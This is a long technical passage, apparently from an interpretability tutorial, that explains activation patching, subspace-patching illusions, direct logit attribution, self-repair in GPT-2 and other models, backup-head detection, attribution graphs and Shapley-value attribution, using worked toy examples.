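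Adding up scores for large groups of components can produce much larger errors. On IOI, replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with their values on a three-name prompt lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact, since replacing their outputs alone lowered the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is corrupted, they push the model towards the wrong name, so corrupting them as well raises the logit difference by about 1.08.

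The forum post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* applies both directions of patching to a whole subcircuit and to everything outside it. In its small example, several subcircuits tied for the best score when the subcircuit itself was patched, and only patching everything outside it separated them.

The sign of a single component's interaction doesn't identify the gate. In IOI, the heads that detect the repeated name have positive interactions, and so do the negative name movers, which lower the correct name's score.

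### Patching and zeroing

Noising and ablation both start from the clean input and damage one component, but they can give different results even when there is no interaction. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this. The paper is a single-author preprint, but the algebra for this result is short enough to check by hand.

Suppose that a network decides between two answers by the sign of a score, and that the score is a fixed base plus one contribution from each component. The receiving input is the one the researcher runs, and the donor input is the one that supplies the patch. Then:

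change from patching a component = its contribution on the donor input − its contribution on the receiving input

change from zeroing a component = − its contribution on the receiving input

Patching depends on the difference between two inputs, while zeroing depends on the component's level on one input. In Khemais's example, every component contributes −0.5 on the receiving input and +1 on the donor input. The score on the receiving input is −1, so a change has to exceed 1 to flip the decision. With three components and a base of 0.5:

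| | Contributions | Score | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving input | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −1 | negative |
| Donor input | 1, 1, 1 | 3.5 | positive |
| Receiving input, one component patched | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | positive |
| Receiving input, one component zeroed | 0, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 | negative |

Patching any single component moves the score by 1.5, which is enough to flip the decision, while zeroing it moves the score by 0.5, which is not. Every component would therefore look decisive to someone who only patched and dispensable to someone who only zeroed.

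Khemais attributes this to redundancy, since the other components still support the old decision after one is gone. But the example also works with a single component. With a base of −0.5, the scores on the receiving and donor inputs are −1 and 0.5, patching again gives 0.5, and zeroing again gives −0.5. Zeroing doesn't change the decision because zero is only a third of the way from the component's contribution on the receiving input (−0.5) to its contribution on the donor input (1). Replacing the contribution with its average over the two inputs, 0.25, raises the score by 0.75, but the result is still negative.

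Zeroing a component can also have a larger effect than patching it, so neither effect is an upper limit on the other. For example, a component that contributes 3 to the score on both inputs has no effect when patched, but zeroing it changes the score by 3.

Noising and denoising both have an effect of 1.5 in this model because the contributions add together. Denoising can give a different result from ablation because the rest of the network is in a different state, and also because the replacement value is different.

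Khemais also trained small transformers to look up values in a list of pairs, with a marker indicating how to read the query. In one of them, patching the output of the first MLP layer between two prompts with different markers flipped the answer 85 per cent of the time. The layer's output differed between the two kinds of prompt along certain directions. With those directions removed from the layer's weights, the network answered 57 per cent of prompts correctly.

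The theorem assumes that changing one component doesn't affect what the others contribute, which is only roughly true of a trained network. Across 39 combinations of ablated components, the more the components interacted, the less often the theory predicted the network's answer (rank correlation −0.83).

### When a patch works through an unused pathway

A successful denoising experiment shows that inserting a certain value can produce the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model normally produces the behaviour this way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a patch can succeed through a route that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

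The problem arises when researchers patch part of a component. Models seem to represent many features as directions in a component's activation, so researchers often change the activation along one direction and leave the rest unchanged. To patch along a unit vector v, they measure how far each of the two activations extends along v, then move the receiving activation along v until it extends as far as the other.

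Makelov and colleagues point out that such a patch works only if the two inputs differ along v and moving along v can change the output. A direction can meet both conditions by being a diagonal between two unrelated directions that each meet only one. Along the disconnected direction, activations differ between the inputs but don't affect later layers. Along the dormant direction, activations could change the output but are the same on both inputs.

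Their toy example is a network with three hidden values, H1, H2 and H3, whose output is 2 × H2 + H3. On an input x, H1 and H3 equal x and H2 is always 0, so the output is x. H1 is disconnected and H2 is dormant. Now patch from the input 5 into the input 1:

| What the patch changes | H1 | H2 | H3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
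| The diagonal between H1 and H2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| H3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Patching H1 or H2 alone doesn't change the output. Patching along the diagonal turns the difference in H1 into a value of 2 for H2, and the output becomes 5, the same as for the other input. Yet H2 is 0 on every input the network could receive. Noising doesn't reveal this problem either. Noising the input 5 along the diagonal gives hidden values of 3, −2 and 5 and an output of 1, so the diagonal looks both sufficient and necessary.

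This can easily happen in the hidden neurons of a transformer's MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on the output. Some methods also choose directions only by their effect. Distributed alignment search, for example, uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching produces the desired output, whether or not the model itself uses that direction.

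Makelov and colleagues used this search on IOI to find a direction in an MLP layer that appeared to encode the positions of the names, although Wang and colleagues had found that the layer contributed very little. They link the same mechanism to fact editing, where changing a layer's weights can alter a fact even if localisation experiments suggest that the layer doesn't store it. In the residual stream, they found another direction for name position and confirmed its role with further mechanistic experiments, so they don't reject patching along directions in general.

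### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that overlaps with those is a normal feature of the network's geometry.

Their strongest argument is that the test for illusions can reject the right answer. The test removes from a direction the part that the next weights ignore and patches along what remains. If most of the effect disappears, the direction is classed as illusory. Wu and colleagues apply the test to H3, which everyone agrees is the right answer in the toy network. The remaining part is 0.4 of H2 and 0.2 of H3. Patching along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which keeps only 20 per cent of the effect, so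 H3 is classed as illusory.

The same calculation for the diagonal gives an output of 2.6, which keeps 40 per cent, so the test penalises the right direction more than the suspect one. Wu and colleagues add that the original code rescales the remaining part to length 1, and they expect this to make the problem worse. But in the toy network, both directions then give an output of 5, so the test can't distinguish them. This is partly because the network outputs a single number, so only one direction matters. An MLP layer writes hundreds of numbers, and the test could still be informative there.

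Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from real models is weak. On IOI, patching along the MLP directions produced the intended answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, while the model answers 91.6 per cent of the original prompts correctly. Makelov and colleagues relied on the reduction in logit difference, which can be large even when the answer stays the same. The IOI result is therefore better evidence that a patch can change the metric through such a route than that it can control the answer.

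Patching along the diagonal still has the same effect in the toy network. A denoising result can't distinguish the true claim that the diagonal can control the output from the false claim that the network copies its input through H2.

### Activations that no input produces

No input to the toy network makes H2 equal to 2. But patching H3 also produces a state that no input does, since H1 is then 1 while H3 is 5. So an unnatural activation doesn't prove that a patch is misleading.

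*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) takes up this distinction, first showing that unnatural activations are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box that lines up with the axes. The paper also measured three common methods, including distributed alignment search and replacing an activation with a reconstruction from learned features. All three moved activations further from the natural distribution than its own sampling variation would explain.

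Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless if it doesn't change the result of later computation, like the mismatch between H1 and H3 in the toy network. It is harmful if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive, like H2. The harm can go undetected if the patch produces the predicted answer on the test prompts but would change the behaviour in some other context. Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim, because a mismatch that later layers cancel out doesn't matter to a claim about the output but can invalidate a claim about one of those layers.

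Patching a whole attention head avoids the diagonal problem inside the head, because the head really produced the inserted value. But the next layer receives a sum of clean and corrupted terms that may not occur on any input. Both patched runs in the interaction formula may therefore rely on unnatural activations.

Grant and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to penalize patched activations that are far from natural ones during the search for directions. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the divergence without making the patches less accurate. A version applied only to the directions that matter for the behaviour also made patches work better on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks. They present this as a first step. The penalty makes harmful divergence less likely, but it doesn't detect whether a given patch works through a pathway the model normally uses.

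## What does a component's direct effect on the output leave out?

Noising a head also changes what later components compute, so a large effect doesn't show whether the head wrote the answer itself or only influenced the heads that did. To separate the two, researchers measure the head's direct effect, the part of its influence that reaches the output without passing through any later component. The direct effect is quick to compute, but it can be zero for a head the behaviour depends on and large for a head the network can do without.

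### Projecting each component onto the answer

Write S for the scale by which the network divides the final residual stream before it computes the logits. S grows with the length of the stream's vector. Let d be the fixed vector that gives the logit of "Mary" minus the one that gives the logit of "John". Apart from a constant that some models add:

logit difference = (d · sum of all outputs) / S = sum over all components of (d · output) / S

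Each component has its own term, and the terms add up to the logit difference. This calculation, called direct logit attribution, takes a single run of the network and works equally well for heads, MLP layers and neurons.

The terms add up only if S is treated as a constant, but S depends on the whole stream, so removing one component changes the divisor for all the others. Suppose that A writes (4, 0), B writes (0, 3), d is (1, 0), and S is the length of the summed vector. The sum is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the logit difference is 4/5 = 0.8. B's term is zero, but removing B leaves (4, 0), which has length 4, so the logit difference rises to 1.

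Wang and colleagues used this kind of projection to check what the name movers do. The more attention a name mover paid to a name, the further its output pointed in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. They left the final scale out of the calculation and report that including an approximation of it gave similar results.

### Holding the later layers still

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define the direct effect by an intervention:

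direct effect = change in the metric after replacing the component's output, with all other components keeping their original outputs

total effect = change in the metric after replacing the component's output, with later components recomputing theirs

Ablation and noising measure total effects. A component's direct effect is the change in the model's output when later components keep their original outputs. If S also keeps its original value, the direct effect is d · (new output − old output) / S. When the new output is zero, this is the component's direct logit attribution with the sign reversed, so we can calculate it without running the intervention.

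Only the residual stream at the last position produces the next token's logits. What a component writes at an earlier position therefore has no direct effect on those logits, and can affect them only after an attention head moves it to the last position.

Since the logits come from a sum, the total effect splits into parts:

total effect = change in the component's own term + changes in later components' terms + effect of the change in S

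The direct effect is the first part alone.

Path patching extends the idea to any chosen route. Wang and colleagues run the model on an IOI sentence and pick a head and a receiver, such as the logits or the input to a later head. They replace the head's output with its value on a three-name sentence, but only along the direct routes from the head to the receiver. The other heads on the way keep their original outputs, and everything after the receiver is recomputed. These direct routes include MLP layers, which may respond to the change, so the direct effect on the logits includes that response and may not match direct logit attribution. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the technique into a general formalism for claims about which routes carry a behaviour.

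### Heads that work through other heads

When Wang and colleagues patched the direct path from each head to the logits, only a few heads in the last layers had large effects. Patching the name movers (9.6, 9.9 or 10.0) lowered the logit difference a lot, and patching the negative name movers (10.7 or 11.10) raised it.

They then used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four made the name movers pay more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Direct logit attribution can't measure this kind of influence.

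The duplicate token and induction heads come one step before the S-inhibition heads. They act at the second "John", so their direct effect on the next word is exactly zero. Yet when Wang and colleagues altered the information these heads carry about the position of the first "John", the drop in the logit difference was at least 88 per cent as large as when they patched the S-inhibition heads.

McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger model, where early layers had almost no direct effect but ablating them had large total effects. Direct logit attribution finds the last step of a circuit, and path patching can then trace the earlier steps one receiver at a time.

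### A loss smaller than the direct effect

Removing a component can lower the logit difference by less than the component's direct effect. The name movers have the largest positive direct effects on IOI, but removing all three barely lowered the logit difference. We might expect a drop at least as large as their direct effects, because removing a component takes away what it wrote and may also disrupt later components that relied on it.

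The explanation is self-repair, in which later components make up part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's own direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The head's own term changed by about −0.5, because its replacement output has almost no direct effect. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later components and the change in S made up for 0.3 of the 0.5 lost.

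If the head had a positive direct effect and the result is negative, the ablation did more harm than the loss of that direct effect explains. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer at a time with its output on other prompts, using 15 alternatives for each, and measured every layer's direct effect before and after. Their metric was the logit of the model's top choice minus the average logit.

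In "The Hydra Effect", a layer's direct effect on the output was larger than the drop caused by ablating that layer, for most prompts and layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the direct effect of attention layer 20, while the direct effects of the other attention layers barely changed. The paper named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

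MLP layers also contributed to the repair. Late MLP layers tend to lower the logit of the token that the model currently favours, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When they ablated an attention layer that had been raising this logit, the MLP layers lowered it less.

A toy model shows why both mechanisms hide a component's direct effect. Let the output be x plus a response from a later component, and let the input set x to 3:

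| | Response when x is 3 | Output | Response when x is 0 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In both rows x has a direct effect of 3, and removing it does not change the output. With erasure, this is because x makes no net contribution even when it is present. With a backup, x does contribute, but the backup replaces its contribution when x is removed.

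In the real model the repair was partial, restoring about 70 per cent of the lost logit at the middle layers, where it was strongest. At layer 23 of 32, the size of that layer's direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variance in the later layers' response. Almost all of that response came from MLP layers erasing less.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backups come from dropout, since it would favor models that still work when parts are missing. McGrath and colleagues say their results disprove this, but dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2. They conjecture that training steps occasionally break a component, which would have a similar effect.

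### Self-repair on ordinary text

IOI sentences and factual prompts are narrow tests, and ablating a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single heads in several model families on text from the models' training data, using a million tokens for most models. For each head, they looked mainly at the 2 per cent of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied a great deal. On some tokens the rest of the network overcompensated, so the correct logit rose after the ablation. For some heads with substantial direct effects, such as head 14 of layer 20 in Pythia 410M, the direct effect hardly predicted the loss from ablation.

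Part of the repair involves no component. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final division uses a smaller S and enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda give the effect exactly for a head with nothing after it but the final normalisation:

change in logit = (old S / new S − 1) × logit + (old S / new S) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the logit is 10, the ratio of the old scale S to the new one is 1.02, and the head's direct effect falls by 0.5. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so a 2 per cent change in scale offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 loss. For one late head in Pythia 160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91 per cent of tokens when the head's output was replaced with output from other text, and on every token when it was replaced with zero. Across many layers, rescaling made up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on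 average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because it depends on capping extreme values.

They also traced erasure to individual neurons. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the early component removes both, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama 7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, a single neuron in the last layer made up for 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. It was rarely the same neuron. In a test on Pythia 160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

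Rushing and Nanda suggest that a network can repair damage that never occurs in normal use because the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer acts to reduce the remaining error. If an early head doesn't move the name, the stream still contains the signal for moving it, and a later head responds to that signal. When they gave the backup name movers the stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups started moving names. But the network didn't seem to repair damage to previous token heads or induction heads, so the idea may apply only to some tasks.

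Partial self-repair may matter little if the goal is only to list the components in a circuit. A few components usually have much larger effects than the rest, so they still stand out when self-repair hides some of their effect. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be misclassified, because the amount of self-repair varies between components.

### Do backups switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that compensate for a failed one are already at work in the intact model, although the word "backup" suggests that they wait until the failure. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge true and false statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons step by step from their normal value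 towards their value on the opposite statement, and measured the contribution of later parts of the network at every step.

The parts' contributions changed along nearly straight lines as the main neurons' signal changed. If a part switched on only when the signal was gone, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 parts Ahmad and colleagues tested (neurons and other directions in the weights), 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 opposed the verdict more strongly when the main neurons' signal was stronger, and the researchers call them counterweights. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B went from opposing the right verdict by 2.1 to supporting it by 3.9 as they weakened and then reversed the signal. On this account, ablation shows what a counterweight does when there is less to oppose, rather than switching it on.

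The lines also predicted steps that Ahmad and colleagues had not used to fit them, with a median error of 9 per cent of each part's range. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the rule, all as counterweights. However, the main evidence comes from one task and from parts chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation, far below Rushing and Nanda's figure, perhaps because swapping in a value from a matched statement reduces the norm of the residual stream less than deleting a head does.

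*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that one mechanism covers every case. It compares fully ablating a group of heads with removing their output only from the input of certain later heads. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of tokens the model already favours, increased their direct contribution when they lost this input. Backup heads did so only after the full ablation. This suggests that copy-suppression heads offset what they read, whereas backup heads respond to a wider change in the computation.

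### Finding backups by removing what they back up

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses self-repair to find backups. In its version of IOI, GPT-2 small has a logit difference of 2.57, and ablating the three name movers lowers it by only 0.28. Ablating the name movers and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Their method takes a set of components that a researcher already knows, here the name movers, and scores every other head:

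score = size of the head's ablation effect with the known set removed − size of its ablation effect with the known set present

The method measures an effect by how far the logits of the whole vocabulary move, weighting each movement by how much it matters to the model's probabilities, so it doesn't require a correct answer. It takes two runs per head plus two shared runs, or 284 runs for the 141 remaining heads.

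Wang and colleagues identified eight backups, and Gong and colleagues tested how well the score separates these from the other 133 heads. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablating one head at a time in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient score on the intact model | 0.665 |
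| Size of the effect after removing the name movers, without the subtraction | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The subtraction matters because some heads have large effects whether or not the name movers are present. The result also depends on which heads are removed, since removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an average of only 0.40.

When only 8 of 141 heads are targets, ROC-AUC can be high even if some non-targets rank near the top. The average precision, which would be 1 if all eight targets came first, was 0.557. A simpler method, measuring how much each head's direct logit attribution changes after removing the name movers, scored 0.971. It did better partly because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effect after the same removal. It also requires knowing the right and wrong names in advance.

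Gong and colleagues checked that the backups are responsible for the repair by removing the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. When the backups are free to change, removing the name movers raises the backups' joint direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups are therefore partly active even in the intact model, which fits the argument of Ahmad and colleagues.

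### Why the intact model may not be enough

Gong and colleagues also prove that scores taken on the intact model can fail completely. Their construction has a known set of components, a backup b and an idle component n, and both b and n have an activation of 1. The output depends on them as follows:

output = q + (1 − q) × b

Here q is 1 when the known set is present and 0 when it is removed. In the intact model q is 1, so the output is 1 whatever the value of b, and ablating either b or n alone has no effect. The gradient with respect to b is 1 − q, which is 0, and the gradient with respect to n is also 0. Any score that uses only a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model must therefore give b and n the same value.

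With the known set removed, the output equals b and is still 1. Ablating b as well lowers it to 0, while ablating n changes nothing.

This result shows that such a network is possible. It doesn't show that real backups are perfectly hidden, and on IOI the best intact-model score did somewhat better than chance. The result also doesn't cover methods that read the weights. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) uses the weights alone to classify all three name movers as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them.

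Conditional co-ablation is also limited because someone has to supply the known set, and the evidence for it is weaker beyond IOI. Its score agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 further tests on four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. In eight other models, the heads it chose completed a circuit for repeating earlier text better than random heads did, but they beat the next strongest induction heads in only five.

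### Heads that push against the answer

Direct effects can also be negative. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers on IOI help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for function-vector heads in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt showed four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B, and the model had to infer the rule to label a fifth pair. For example, a pair might get an A if its numbers add up to more than 7. Wang selected heads by direct logit attribution and then patched each head's direct route to the output. Heads that moved the output towards the correct label are writers, and heads that moved it away are cancellers.

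Across two kinds of rule in each model, zeroing the cancellers on new prompts raised accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. In Pythia 410M, on one kind of rule, the effects on the logit difference were:

| Heads zeroed | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| 8 writers | −0.25 |
| 6 cancellers | +0.29 |
| All 14 | 0.00 |

Someone who ablated all 14 heads together would conclude that they don't matter. The joint effect was within 0.09 of the sum of the separate effects in all six settings, so little of this cancellation seems to be self-repair. The heads that push against the answer mostly do so whether or not the heads that write it are ablated.

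The models were poor at these tasks. Pythia 410M got 54.6 per cent right with the cancellers in place and 61.4 per cent without them, where chance is 50 per cent. Heads may well work against the answer more often on tasks that a model has barely learned. Whether a head counts as a canceller also depends on the task. When the model had to produce antonyms, zeroing the same six heads lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56, so they supported the answer on that task.

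### Attribution graphs

Direct effects between components can be combined into a map of a whole computation, called an attribution graph. Anthropic introduced these graphs in March 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*. The method replaces a model's MLP layers with a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate them using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for building these graphs, computes the direct effect of each active feature and input token on every other feature and on the output logits. It does the same for error nodes, which represent what the transcoder fails to reproduce.

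*Paper of the Day*, a reader's summary of the method, explains that these effects are linear because the method holds the attention patterns and normalisation scales fixed at their values for the given prompt. Direct logit attribution makes the same assumption about S, and this method extends it to every layer and to attention. The method therefore leaves out any influence that works by changing where a head attends. On IOI, the S-inhibition heads work this way, so a graph built with this method could show the name movers copying "Mary" but not why they attended to "Mary" instead of "John".

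A graph also describes one run of the intact model, so a backup component that is inactive in that run would have weak connections in the graph or none. The graph is computed from a replacement model, which may produce the same output in a different way than the original model does. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps a model takes.

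For these reasons, *circuit-tracer* also lets users set features to chosen values and see how the output changes. If suppressing a feature changes the output as the graph predicts, that supports the connection. If little changes, the connection may be wrong, or later components may have compensated for the suppression. Repeating the test with the later components held at their original values can distinguish these two explanations.

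## What does a Shapley value average over?

The Shapley value averages a component's effect over many states of the rest of the network, with a different subset of the other components switched off in each. Noising, denoising and conditional co-ablation each measure the effect in one chosen state. Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members.

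### Components as players

To apply the idea to a network, we treat the components as players and a metric such as the logit difference as the winnings. For any subset S of the components:

v(S) = the metric when the components in S compute as usual and replacement values stand in for the outputs of all the others

Now switch the components on one at a time, in some order. Each one changes the metric by some amount when its turn comes, and its Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible order:

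Shapley value of i = average over all orders of [v(components before i, plus i) − v(components before i)]

A component is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between, so every subset size gets the same weight in the average.

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the total that satisfies four conditions, or axioms, which Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, list. In plain words:

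- The scores add up to the total, which is v(all components) − v(no components).
- Two components that make the same difference to every subset get the same score.
- A component that makes no difference to any subset gets zero.
- If a metric is the sum of two others, a component's score on it is the sum of its scores on those two.

### The same score for AND and OR

The table compares three ways an output could depend on two components, A and B. In each case, the output is 1 when both are on.

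| | A AND B | A OR B | Half of A plus half of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A on | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only B on | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A's effect when it comes first | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A's effect when it comes second | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing A reduces the output to zero in the first network, leaves it unchanged in the second and halves it in the third, yet A's Shapley value is 0.5 in all three.

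A's effect when it comes first is its denoising effect, because B is still off. Its effect when it comes second is its noising effect. If we treat everything outside a component as a single second player, which is either clean or corrupted, then:

Shapley value = (noising effect + denoising effect) / 2 = denoising effect + interaction / 2

For name mover 9.9 on IOI, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a denoising effect of 2.575, the largest of any head, and a noising effect of only 0.294, which ranks 12th. The average is 1.43. A head with the two effects swapped would have the same average, although the model would depend on it far more.

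With all 144 heads of GPT-2 small as separate players, each head comes first in 1/144 of the orders and last in another 1/144. These two positions carry only 1.4 per cent of the weight in the average. The rest comes from states in which some of the other heads are present and others are not, where a head's effect can be quite different. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that head 10.7, a negative name mover, lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact network but by only 0.62 when S-inhibition head 8.6 is corrupted. When the three name movers are corrupted, head 10.7 raises the logit difference by 0.27.

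The match with patching is also less exact when there are many players. A head's effect when it comes last still equals its noising effect, provided that "off" means its corrupted value. Its effect when it comes first can differ from its denoising effect, because later components respond to the inserted value in a denoising run but stay at their replacement values in the game. Parts that aren't players, such as the MLP layers, also process the clean input even when every head is off. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, which applies Shapley values to brain damage, handles a similar problem by adding "the rest of the brain" as a player alongside 150 named areas.

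### Cost and sampling

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires measuring the metric for every subset of heads. Ten heads have 1,024 subsets, but 144 heads have 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) ran GPT-2 small on all 1,024 subsets of ten IOI heads, for five samples of prompts, in about 21 minutes on one CPU.

For larger sets, researchers average over a random sample of orders. Each order requires a series of runs, with one more component turned off each time. With 144 heads and 1,000 orders, this takes about 143,000 runs per prompt, compared with 145 for noising each head once. The estimate has no systematic error, but cutting its random error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many orders.

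*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) describes two ways to identify the top components with fewer runs. The first is to stop following an order once the network's accuracy falls below a threshold, and to count the remaining effects in that order as zero. The second is to keep a range of plausible values for each component and continue sampling only those whose range still includes the cut-off for the top group. In an image network with 2,976 filters (units that each respond to one visual pattern), the second method needed fewer than 10,000 samples for most filters instead of around 100,000. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with that of plain sampling. The first method reduced the number of runs by roughly another factor of ten.

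Stopping early is safer when the metric is accuracy than when it is the logit difference. Once most of an image classifier's filters are off, its accuracy stays near zero, so removing more barely changes it. The logit difference has no such floor, and corrupting more heads can raise it again, as happened on the IOI task.

### Lesions in brains and small networks

Neuroscientists had the same problem before anyone studied circuits in language models. They infer what a brain region does from what an animal or patient loses when that region is damaged, but one region can compensate for another. In the Sprague effect, a first lesion disrupts a behaviour and a second lesion elsewhere partly or fully restores it. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, proposed calculating Shapley values from experiments that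 disable several elements at once, a method they called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. They tried it on a model of the neurons that control swimming in lampreys and on data from experiments that switched off parts of cats' brains by cooling them.

Biologists can rarely test every combination. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) reanalysed experiments on the worm *C. elegans* in which other researchers had destroyed pairs of sensory neurons with a laser and counted how often the worms reached chemicals that attract them. Eight pairs can be intact or destroyed in 256 combinations, and the data covered 31. Kaufman and colleagues trained a regression model on those 31 to predict the rest, and its predictions explained 65 to 80 per cent of the variance in held-out experiments. One pair, called ASE,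 had the highest Shapley value for all four chemicals tested. Another, ASH, had a negative value, meaning that the worms would on average do better without it. This is consistent with later experiments showing that ASH helps worms avoid toxic chemicals.

In an artificial network, researchers can test as many combinations as computing time allows. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a very small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. They removed its neurons and connections one at a time, then in combinations, using 1,000 random orders. Removing neuron 0 alone had little effect on the score, but neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value. Removing only the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than removing any other connection. The network therefore plays better without the neuron than with a damaged version of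 it, perhaps because the damaged neuron keeps sending signals that disrupt the others.

Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that removing elements one at a time gives biased results. That is fair if the aim is to estimate an average over all combinations. But removing neuron 0 alone is the correct way to test what happens if it fails in an otherwise intact network, and the result is that little happens.

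### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou scored all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, with its accuracy on ImageNet photographs as the metric. "Off" meant fixing a filter's output at its average over many images. A few filters turned out to matter enormously when removed together:

| Filters removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74 per cent |
| 10 with the highest Shapley values | 38 per cent |
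| 20 with the highest Shapley values | 8 per cent |
| 20 at random | No change |

Removing the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values reduced the network's accuracy to chance. When filters were ranked by neuron conductance, a score based on integrated gradients, it took about twice as many to have the same effect. Removing many filters at once should favour Shapley values, since they average over networks with many filters missing. The result doesn't show that Shapley values predict the effect of removing one filter better than removing that filter directly does.

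The metric can be something other than accuracy on the original data. For a network that predicts gender from photographs of faces, Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. They then removed the filters with the most negative Shapley values. Accuracy for Black women rose from 54.7 to 81.9 per cent, and average accuracy from 84.9 to 91.7 per cent, while performance on the original data fell slightly.

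Another test looked for the filters that let an attacker fool Inception-v3 with tiny changes to an image. Removing 16 of them cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent and lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 74 to 67 per cent. The paper warns that an attacker who knows which filters are gone can still design a new attack. These Shapley values describe each filter's contribution to one attack on one network.

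### Experts and heads in language models

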